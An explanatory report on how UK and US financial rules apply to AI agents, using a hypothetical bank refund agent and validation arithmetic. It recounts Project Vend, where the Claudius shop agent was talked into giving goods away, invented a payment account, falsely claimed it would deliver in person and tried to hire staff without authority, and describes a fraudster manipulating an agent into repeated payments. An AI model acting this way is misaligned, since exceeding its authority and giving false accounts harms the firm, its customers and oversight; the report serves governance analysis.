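# AI agents between staff and software: how existing rules classify them and where gaps open

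## What is an AI agent, and why does its legal category matter?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Firms now use AI agents to answer customers, screen job applications, process invoices, write code and pay refunds, tasks that employees did before and in many places still do. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person and under that person's control, and an AI system does not become one just by being called an agent.

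Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules that might apply to AI agents before such agents existed, with either people or things in mind. Staff have duties, can explain themselves and can lose their jobs, while software has an owner, a version number and perhaps a defect. An AI agent has some features of each, so the same mistake can have quite different consequences depending on which rules a court or supervisor applies.

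### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. This is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, such a model can draft a letter about a refund but cannot pay one. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it. The program sends the model a goal and standing instructions (together often called the system prompt), a list of available tools, and whatever the customer has just typed. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, for example to look up an account or pay £40 into it. The program checks the request against the agent's permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the account lookup failed, the next output might be a second attempt, a question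 to the customer or a request to pass the case to a human colleague. The loop continues until the task is finished or the program stops it.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, identify five working features that match this description. An AI agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and puts them in order. It calls outside tools, which Nannini and colleagues consider the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or moving money. It uses the results to adjust its plan. Agents vary in how independently they work. Some need a human click before every action, while others run through dozens of steps with none.

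Two details of this design matter for the law. The first is that the model and the agent are separate things, often made by different companies. A firm that sells a customer-service agent may have built it on a model that it rents from another company and cannot inspect.

The other is where the limits sit. A developer can write "never refund more than £500" into the instructions, but this limit works only if the model follows it, and a cunning customer may find a message that overcomes it. Or the developer can build the limit into the payment tool, which will then reject a larger sum whatever the model produces. The foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 research paper from the DFSA, a Dubai financial regulator, says that the implications of such systems depend on their access and the controls around their actions, as well as on what the model can do. That seems right, because an agent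 that can only read accounts can give a customer wrong information, while one that can also make payments can empty an account.

### Part employee, part program

The best-known example is *Project Vend*, in which the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, message suppliers (Andon Labs played the wholesaler), keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee.

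Much of this looks like a job. Claudius had a delegated task, access to the systems it needed, and wide discretion over what to stock, what to charge and how to reply. Its failures also resembled a person's. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it did not take up the offer. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was handing them out again within days. Anthropic wrote up the month as a performance review and concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

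The agent also failed in ways that human employees rarely do. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It told them that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic then swapped Claudius's underlying model for Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but kept the shop, the name and the role. No employer can change a disappointing shopkeeper in this way. The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers this period, in which Claudius also received better tools and ran machines in New York and London as well as San Francisco. The business began to make money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure. Its staff now made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a person still had to approve purchases.

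Anthropic also had a second AI agent, with the title of chief executive, manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and, as Anthropic noted, shared many of the same blind spots. Banks commonly have a second person check the first person's work. A second agent running on the same model is a much weaker check, which is one way that treating an AI agent as an extra member of staff is misleading.

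The improved Claudius remained easy to manipulate. One employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the post. Another employee nearly obtained a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, which a 1958 US statute forbids. Neither agent raised the problem, but a colleague did. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was below California's minimum wage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) retells the experiment and adds a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

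This was one tiny business, many of its customers were trying to trick the agent for fun, and Anthropic has since replaced the models involved with stronger ones. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a bank today. But the mix of staff-like and software-like features doesn't depend on the model. A firm can delegate work to an AI agent and control it with procedures, much as it would a junior employee. It can also copy, edit or delete the agent, or run it in three cities at once.

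### What a legal category decides

A legal category matters mainly because it determines who owes a duty, what standard applies to the conduct, what evidence counts and which sanction follows.

Suppose a bank sends £500 to the wrong person. The error is the same whether a clerk or a payments program sent the money, but the rules treat the two cases differently. A clerk may personally owe duties to the bank and to a regulator. The standard is roughly what a careful and honest clerk would have done, and the evidence includes what she saw and understood. She risks a warning, dismissal or, in a bad enough case, exclusion from the industry. If a program sent the money, any duties belong to the people who made, sold, checked or ran it. Investigators read test records and logs to find out whether the program worked as it should, not what it understood. The outcome may be compensation, a repair or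 an order to switch it off.

Five bodies of rules could plausibly apply to an AI agent in a bank. Rules on staff conduct set standards for individuals who work in finance. US supervisory guidance on model validation calls for independent checks on the quantitative methods that banks use. The EU AI Act places duties on those who develop or deploy AI systems. Product liability law makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products, and agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. A single payment can fall under several of these, and resolving a question under one does not resolve it under the others.

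Rules for things fit AI agents awkwardly because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, many regulatory frameworks assume that an AI system is a static artefact whose effects on the world pass through a human user. An AI agent can act directly and may change its approach partway through a task. Rules for staff also fit awkwardly, because they assume somebody who can understand a duty and has something to lose by breaking it.

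Three kinds of gap can open where rules fit AI agents poorly. This classification is specific to this reference, and its labels are not legal terms.

In a scope gap, no rule of the regime applies to the AI agent. An example would be a code that binds only "individuals" and does not otherwise cover software. In a fit gap, a rule applies, but its tests or sanctions do not work on an AI agent. For example, a test of honesty requires a provable state of mind, and a fine requires a defendant with its own money. In an allocation gap, rules apply to several parties, but no party clearly bears the duty or the loss. The bank, the seller of the agent and the company behind the model may each reasonably argue that one of the others was responsible for the problem. Meanwhile, whoever first suffered the loss continues to bear it.

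A gap in the law is not always a fault. Criminal law does not punish a dog for biting a postman, and few people object, because the owner can be made to pay compensation. Similarly, the lack of a rule addressed to an AI agent may do no harm if a rule addressed to the firm covers the same conduct. Whether such a rule exists has to be checked for each legal regime.

### How much autonomy UK financial firms allow

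How urgent this is depends on what firms let their agents do. *The Mills Review*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, says firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. It also says this is no reason to rush into writing rules.

The most detailed UK figures come from a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England ran jointly, the fourth in a series. The Bank published the results in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October; the figures here come from a news report published the next day, DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026). The 196 firms that responded included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within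 twelve months.

| What firms use AI agents for | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, except that certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several types of agent. In a sample of this size, 2% is about two firms.

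The most common agents help with office productivity and coding. About 16% of respondents used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including those that planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for any one of the most sensitive activities (executing trades, initiating payments, approving outcomes for customers). Internal controls appeared less common than internal policies. While 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

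Other counts are very different. The trade publication CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) summarises a global survey in which 52% of firms were "experimenting" with agentic AI.

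The gap between 93% and 2% probably reflects different meanings of "autonomy" more than differences between banks. Many agents are autonomous if the term includes paying a routine invoice under fixed rules, but very few are if it means starting a course of action with little oversight. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption sceptically because the industry has no clear definition. The UK survey does separate the levels of autonomy, but its coverage is limited. The two authorities present it as evidence about the firms that took part, and firms willing to complete the long version may well have more AI to report.

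### The refund agent

This report uses the same invented example for each regime below. A bank operating in the UK, the EU and the US buys a refund agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The agent chats with the bank's customers and decides on their refund requests. It may pay up to £500 on its own, but a human employee must approve anything larger.

A fraudster persuades the agent to make eight payments of £500. Each payment is within the limit, so none goes to an employee for approval, and the bank loses £4,000.

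In another chat, with an honest customer, the agent promises to waive a fee of £300. The bank's terms do not allow the waiver.

The refund agent's task is unusual, because few firms in the UK survey expect to let agents initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Its level of autonomy is much more common. It acts alone within a rule and needs human involvement above a threshold. Buying such a system from outside is also common. According to DIGIT, third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material.

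Some facts are still unknown, including how thoroughly the bank tested the agent, what the bank's contract with the vendor says about losses, and whether the customer acted in reliance on the promised £300.

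## Do rules on staff conduct reach an AI agent?

If the bank had given its refund desk to a clerk, regulation would have applied to her before she paid anyone. The bank would have checked her background, told her which conduct rules applied, trained her in them and assigned her a supervisor. If she then behaved badly, her regulator could fine her or bar her from the industry. None of these steps can be applied to an AI agent under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime or the rules of the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Both regimes do cover the people around the agent, but it is hard to work out what they require those people to do.

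| Step | With a human employee | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The firm checks honesty and competence | The firm tests the agent and checks its vendor |
| Certification or registration | The firm certifies people in certain roles (UK) or registers them with FINRA (US) | No equivalent for the agent itself |
| Training | The firm teaches the rules and how they apply | Developers change the instructions, the tools or the model |
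| Supervision | A manager reviews the person's work | Staff set permissions, read logs and approve larger actions |
| Conduct rules | The person owes duties in her own right | Only the firm and its staff owe duties |
| Discipline | Warning, dismissal or fine | Correction, tighter limits or replacement |
| Ban | The regulator excludes the person from the industry | The firm switches the agent off, and other firms may keep using it |

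### Whom the UK rules bind

Under the UK regime, regulators approve each of a firm's senior managers, and the firm certifies employees in other roles that could do significant harm. Conduct rules apply to both groups and to most of the remaining staff.

The FCA's *COCON 1.1 Application* applies the regulator's conduct rules to senior managers, certified employees, directors and every other employee, except people who work only in certain support roles. Exempt staff include receptionists, cleaners, drivers and invoice processors. People who process data are also exempt, but only if the work does not require significant discretion or judgement. A clerk who decides refund requests is in none of these roles, so the rules would apply to her.

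Like a member of the bank's staff, the refund agent talks to customers, exercises discretion and spends the bank's money. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines "employee" to include people who personally provide services under the firm's supervision, direction or control, so an agency temp who is not on the firm's payroll counts. The refund agent also comes from an outside supplier and works under the bank's control, but it is not a person, so the conduct rules do not cover it. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's Mills Review, cites statements from the Law Commission of England and Wales that AI systems have no legal personality and that nobody can sue or prosecute them.

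### Would the rules work if they did apply?

Extending the regime to AI agents would not solve much, because several of its steps depend on things that only people have.

Under the certification rules, a firm must satisfy itself each year that a certified employee is fit and proper, which covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. An employee who gives investment advice would need a certificate, but a refund clerk probably would not. A bank can test an AI agent's competence more thoroughly than a person's, since it can run thousands of invented requests before the agent deals with real customers. However, an agent has no personal finances to assess, and its good record is weaker evidence of fitness if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

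Regulators already deal with software that acts on its own in algorithmic trading, where they vet the people responsible for it. In the UK, an employee who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, or monitors whether it still complies with the rules, needs a certificate. FINRA requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying certain trading algorithms to register, along with those who supervise that work day to day. Neither regime has an equivalent role for someone who approves an AI customer-service agent, but regulators could add one without deciding what an AI agent is.

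The conduct rules themselves raise a different problem. The FCA's *COCON 2 Individual conduct rules* has six that apply to all covered staff:

1. Act with integrity.
2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Be open and cooperative with regulators.
4. Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.
5. Observe proper standards of market conduct.
6. Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

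Where the sixth rule applies, it displaces the fourth.

An investigator could apply the second rule to an AI agent fairly well by comparing its actions with those of a careful clerk. The investigator could ask, for example, whether it checked the account history, or whether it treated the eighth request from the same person like the first. Integrity is harder to assess because it usually depends on what someone knew or intended. The sixth rule includes a duty of good faith, which the FCA defines in terms of honesty, fair and open dealing, and consistency with customers' reasonable expectations. If the bank refused to honour the refund agent's promise to waive a £300 fee, that might well fail to meet the customer's expectations, even if nobody had lied.

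The duty to be open with regulators is also hard to apply to an agent. An investigator can ask the agent why it made the payment, but it generates its answer after the event, and that answer may not match what led to the payment. The logs are better evidence. So even if the FCA closed the scope gap by extending its conduct rules to agents, the rules would still fit them poorly.

Firms must also notify staff of the rules and take all reasonable steps to ensure that they understand how the rules apply to them. For an AI agent, a developer could quickly add all six rules to the system prompt. The bank would then have to test whether the agent's behaviour had changed, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

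Bans are much less effective against AI agents than against staff. The FCA can prohibit an unfit individual from working in regulated finance, and firms filling the more sensitive roles must ask previous employers for references, so a new employer can learn of an adviser's dishonesty. If a bank switches off a refund agent, the vendor can sell the same product to another bank the next day, and there is no register where the buyer could find out what happened.

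### What a senior manager must do

The regime applies much more clearly to the people in charge. The main test is in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the 2000 Act. A senior manager commits misconduct if the firm contravened a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the contravention.

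The regulator must prove each element, as the law firm Walker Morris explains in *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps*. Parliament first wrote the test so that managers had to satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Critics called this a presumption of guilt, and according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the present duty replaced it on 10 May 2016. If records are poor and nobody can reconstruct why an AI agent acted, the uncertainty now counts against the regulator's case rather than against the manager, as it would have under the earlier version.

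Senior managers also have four conduct rules of their own. They must disclose to regulators what regulators would reasonably expect to know. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control, that it complies with regulation, and that they delegate their responsibilities only to "an appropriate person" and oversee the result.

Deploying software is probably not delegation in the sense the rule intends. Banks have used automatic payment systems for decades without anyone suggesting that it is. If handing refund decisions to an AI agent did count as delegation, a literal reader could say that the manager had breached the rule, since the agent is not a person. On the likelier reading, the manager would still have to keep the agent under effective control, and would have delegated its oversight to a human colleague, who must be appropriate.

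It is less obvious which senior manager is responsible for the agent. *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, recounts that the FCA consulted on whether to create a specific AI responsibility, but firms still allocate the responsibility themselves. According to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*, the FCA places technology systems, including AI, within the Chief Operations and Risk functions in larger firms. The manager of any business area is also responsible for AI used there. For the refund agent, that could mean the heads of operations, risk and retail banking. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats identifying the responsible managers as one of the first questions that firms face.

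Regulators can pursue several people over one failure, so shared responsibility does not necessarily excuse anyone, but it makes each person's share harder to define. In the case described in A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, had an unusually simple task because the executive, a Mr Hunter, had at various times performed some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. A&O Shearman's lawyers think that responsibility for failures of systems and controls will seldom rest with one senior manager. An AI agent that links several departments' systems is likely to make each manager's share even harder to define.

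### FINRA supervises the firm's system

FINRA's by-laws are more explicit than the UK rules about who is covered. An associated person is essentially a natural person who helps to run a member firm or works in its securities business. Many associated persons, including those who sell securities, must pass examinations and register through their firm. Their supervisors generally must also register as principals. Before applying to register someone, the firm must investigate that person's character, reputation, qualifications and experience. A firm could not register an AI agent, even if it did well in the examinations, because it is not a natural person.

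Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its associated persons that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must put its procedures in writing and assign each registered person to a supervisor. These requirements are also written for people. But in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), FINRA treats generative AI as it would "any other technology or tool", so existing rules continue to apply and the firm's supervisory system must suit its business. The rules therefore cover an AI agent as part of the firm's activities, not as a member of staff.

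FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the regulator's report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. Some of these risks resemble problems with a new recruit, in that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, lack specialist knowledge or misuse sensitive data. Other risks are specific to software. A chain of automated steps may be hard to trace afterwards, and a badly designed reward function (the score a system learns to maximise) may lead an agent to act against investors' interests.

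FINRA's suggestions are cautious. Firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory problems, and might think about how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, how to track its actions and how to restrict them. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when, all of which would help a bank investigate the eight refunds.

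FINRA created no new duty in the report, and it phrased most of its advice on agents as things firms may consider. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* argues that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once an AI system can take action, making Rule 3110 and Rule 3120, on supervisory controls, central. That overstates what the report requires, but it may be a good forecast of what FINRA's examiners will look for.

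A firm can breach FINRA Rule 3110 by having an inadequate supervisory system, even if no employee behaved badly. The firm still has this duty if it buys the agent from a vendor. *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, from the compliance consultancy ACA Group, stresses that a firm's supervision must cover outsourced activities.

### Do managers know what reasonable steps are?

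UK regulators think the existing regime is enough. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*. This position has merit because a duty to control one's business effectively still applies when a new model appears, whereas a detailed list of AI controls might be out of date within months. The FCA's Mills Review adds that personal liability can restrain firms that would otherwise pursue growth above all else and treat fines as a business expense.

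Mills does expect the regime to come under strain as AI systems gain autonomy. The review sets out five human roles. An operator uses the AI system as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant decides on its recommendations. Mills considers that the regime works effectively for all three. An approver authorises actions that the system has prepared, and oversight becomes more difficult. An observer monitors a system that acts within set boundaries. Mills sees a "pressure point" in this last role because responsibility is still clear on paper, but meaningful human control is likely to be difficult to show.

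The refund agent has a human approver for payments above £500 and, at best, an observer for those below. All eight fraudulent payments are therefore among those where Mills expects the most trouble.

Mills drew on 140 written submissions and reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model. This is weaker support for the regime than it may appear, because regulated firms seldom volunteer for heavier personal liability and the present test leaves the burden of proof with the regulator. Firms did want to know how the test applies. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry body's submission, asked for targeted clarity, particularly where unregulated technology providers are involved. Some of its members favoured worked examples, while others wanted further guidance only where evidence showed a clearly defined problem.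 Legal experts had complained more sharply in January that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers "on the hook" for AI failings, as Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*.

The FCA's main response so far is *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice published on 19 October and updated on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. In an article that LawFuel republished as *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies governance and accountability as one of three main subjects, alongside operational resilience and the treatment of customers. It expects closer supervisory scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

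A media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) warns against depending too heavily on suppliers. This risk is especially relevant to a bank whose refund agent runs on a model that neither the bank nor its vendor built.

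David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published on 18 November, that AI exposes an accountability gap in senior management and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. His criticism is plausible because the findings give examples of good and poor practice, while a manager defending a decision needs to know where the minimum lies between them. The FCA has since repeated in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) that obligations remain with firms and their senior managers, which identifies who is responsible but not how much they must do.

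Still, the uncertainty is easy to overstate, because bank managers already know that staff who can make payments need limits, that someone should look for unusual patterns and that records matter. The Mills Review similarly recommends to the FCA monitoring the system's behaviour, continuing to test it after deployment, detecting when it moves outside expected bounds and acting on what the monitoring finds. Even without new guidance, a manager who did none of this would struggle to call that reasonable. The UK survey's figures on monitoring suggest that many firms may be falling short of this standard.

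The standard is much less clear where a manager has little power to check or change what matters. If the model's developer updates it overnight and the agent becomes slightly easier to deceive, must the bank rerun all its tests before opening the next morning? Should it refuse to buy from a vendor that will not give notice of updates? How much expert advice must a head of operations take before trusting the vendor's own results? Guidance would be most useful on questions like these. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and left the decision to the FCA's board and executives.

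### What "digital employee" status changes

Some banks have started to describe AI agents as staff. In mid-2025 BNY, a large US bank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had dozens of "digital employees" with company logins and human managers. The agents' tasks included fixing weaknesses in code and checking payment instructions.

Adding an AI agent to the organisation chart as a "digital employee" does not change its legal status. It is not a natural person, so it is not an associated person under FINRA's rules. In the UK, it would not become an employee for the purposes of the conduct rules, and its managers could not deflect an investigation by blaming it.

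But the practical arrangements can affect how the law applies to people. A separate login lets the bank limit what each agent can reach and tell its actions apart from those of colleagues. A named manager gives investigators someone to question. If a UK bank adopted BNY's arrangement, that manager would normally fall under the conduct rules and would personally have to supervise the agent with due skill, care and diligence. Making one manager responsible narrows the allocation gap, where operations, risk and retail banking each assume that one of the others is watching the agent.

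Having a manager supervise an AI agent would only work if the manager had real control over it. Someone who nominally manages two hundred copies of an agent, but cannot change its instructions and never hears about model updates, can do little to supervise it. Practices from staff management may help. For instance, the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* recommends that a departing senior manager leave comprehensive handover notes covering any ongoing matter the successor would expect to know about. A bank could sensibly require similar notes from a vendor that replaces the model inside the bank's refund agent.

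### The eight refunds

If a clerk had made the eight payments, the bank would have first asked whether she was working with the fraudster, whether she was careless, and why the fourth or fifth request did not make her suspicious. But the refund agent made them, and nobody who owed a duty was present when the money left. The investigation therefore has to begin with the people who set up and supervised the agent.

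The obvious weakness is that the £500 limit restricts each payment but not the total, so a fraudster who learns of it can ask again. Payment systems have long used daily caps and alerts for repeated transactions, so investigators would ask who approved the limit, whether anyone proposed a cap, and whether testers tried repeated requests. An employee who overlooked the problem may have breached the duty of skill, care and diligence, and investigators could assess that without anyone explaining how a language model works.

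The statutory test for a senior manager first requires a regulatory contravention by the bank, and losing £4,000 to a fraudster is not in itself one. The FCA would probably have to show that the bank had not taken reasonable care to organise and control its affairs. It would then need to show that a particular manager was responsible for the activity and had failed to take reasonable steps. It might well not pursue a loss this small unless the refunds revealed a weakness across the whole bank.

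FINRA regulates broker-dealers, so its rules would not cover the refunds if they were for ordinary bank charges. If the bank's brokerage affiliate used the same agent to refund commissions, Rule 3110 would apply, and examiners could ask whether the affiliate's supervisory system was reasonably designed to catch repeated payments.

Now suppose that everyone did their job well. The bank capped daily refunds, tested the agent against known tricks and monitored its payments, but the fraudster spread the requests over eight accounts and used wording that no tester had seen. There may then be no misconduct by anyone. *Financial services*, a case report in the Law Gazette, describes how the FCA's predecessor fined a manager £100,000 for failing to take reasonable steps over serious flaws in a firm's governance and risk management. The manager went to the Upper Tribunal, which decided in *Pottage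 v FSA* (2012) that the regulator had not proved misconduct, so serious flaws in a business do not automatically make its manager culpable.

The bank would then bear the £4,000 loss, as it would if a fraudster had fooled a careful clerk. This is tolerable because conduct rules set standards for people and were never meant to guarantee that someone is to blame. A separate question is whether the bank is liable to outsiders for the agent's acts, as employers are for their staff's acts under vicarious liability.

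A trick that deceives the refund agent may work in every chat the agent is having, whereas one that deceives the clerk may not work on her colleague. The statutory test covers contraventions that continue as well as those that begin, so the speed of the response matters. A manager may have a good defence for the first eight refunds, but that defence will be much harder to make if the bank finds out on Monday and the agent is still paying on Friday.

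## Is an AI agent a model that a bank must validate?

A manager who must take reasonable steps to control an AI agent will want to test it, but the conduct rules contain no method for doing so. US banks have had a method for testing other software, called model validation, since 2011. People who did not build the model check that its design is sound and that it works as intended, both at first and over time. If the refund agent counted as a model, the bank could run these checks before the agent paid anyone.

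Engineers use "model" to mean the language model inside the refund agent, while bank supervisors use it to mean a method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. For years, US guidance left room for argument over whether the first kind of model also counted as the second. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images, from the guidance.

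### What a validator does

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

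SR 11-7 set out three core elements of validation, which are easiest to follow with an ordinary model, such as one that scores applicants for personal loans.

A validator begins with conceptual soundness. For a credit-scoring model, this means asking why the developers chose these variables, whether the past borrowers in the data resemble the people who will apply now, and whether the score gets worse as an applicant's debts rise, as it should.

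Once the model is in use, ongoing monitoring checks that it still suits current conditions. Staff look for changes in the mix of applicants, faults in the incoming data and signs that loan officers often override the score.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year, about 30 should have defaulted. If 60 did, the bank needs to adjust the model or replace it.

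This works well for a loan model because the model produces an estimate, someone decides what to do with it, and the bank can later compare it with what happened. The refund agent issues a payment rather than an estimate for someone to act on and check later.

### Where the method fails on an AI agent

Conceptual soundness is hard to judge because nobody can read a language model's design the way a validator reads a loan model's. A language model has billions of internal numbers, none of which stands for anything like income or debt. Neither the bank nor its vendor can see those numbers or the training data. A validator can still usefully assess the system around the model, including the instructions, tools and payment limits. For example, someone who studied only a diagram of the refund agent could notice that it has no cap on total refunds.

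A bank can monitor a loan model monthly or quarterly because small drifts cause damage slowly, but an AI agent can cause damage before the next report. In draft minutes from the NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, a speaker warns that a single mistake by an agentic system may set off more mistakes and spread through a process too fast for anyone to stop it. The bank also needs to know which system it is monitoring. If the supplier replaces the language model, last month's figures describe a different system. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* lists a provider changing its model, along with outages and cyberattacks, among the events that banks and regulators need to understand.

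Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of validation to apply to an agent, because the agent made no forecast to compare with what happened. The bank might learn weeks later, or never, that a refund went to a fraudster. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer who then gives up, no record shows the error. Employees can review a sample of the decisions, but their opinions are a weaker standard than a borrower's actual default.

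So the problem is mostly a fit gap. A validator can apply each element to an AI agent and learn something, but less than from the same work on a loan model.

### How many tests would be enough?

Banks can partly make up for this by testing the agent on invented cases before using it with customers. Such testing is demanding, as two short calculations show.

Suppose that a complicated refund takes twenty steps (finding the account, reading the fee history, checking the terms and so on) and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty go right is

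0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. Nearly one case in five would contain at least one error, although a validator who graded the steps separately would see an excellent record. To get whole cases right 99% of the time, the agent would need about 99.95% on each step.

Real errors are not fully independent. An agent that misreads an account at the third step may keep misreading it, concentrating errors in fewer cases. It may also detect a failed lookup and retry it. For both reasons, the true figure could be better than 82%, but the validator has to test whole cases to find out, because testing individual steps is not enough.

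The other calculation concerns how many cases. Say the bank wants to show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the bank needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The bank therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if it plans the test to allow one failure. A target of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict, because a bank with 100,000 refund requests a year could meet it and still get nearly 100 wrong.

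A computer can run 3,000 invented chats overnight, but grading them takes longer because somebody has to decide whether each refund was right. If the bank uses another language model to grade them, that model may miss the same problems the agent misses, as happened with the two agents in Anthropic's shop.

The result also applies only to the version the bank tested. If a new model came out each month, repeating the full exercise would take 36,000 trials a year. The bank could run a shorter set after a minor update, but someone would have to judge that the update was minor, and the bank is badly placed to do that for a model it cannot inspect.

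Even a run with no failures is weak evidence that an agent can resist fraud. The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future cases, but a fraudster keeps trying different wordings until one works and then reuses it. A weakness that appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary chats has a 97% chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials. Banks can find such weaknesses more effectively by hiring people to attack the agent, but this produces a list of known tricks rather than a failure rate.

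### The April 2026 guidance leaves AI agents out

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet from its handbook for bank examiners.

Under the new definition, a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes, along with clearer advice on matching the amount of checking to a model's importance and simpler expectations for models bought from vendors. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more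 than $30 billion in assets.

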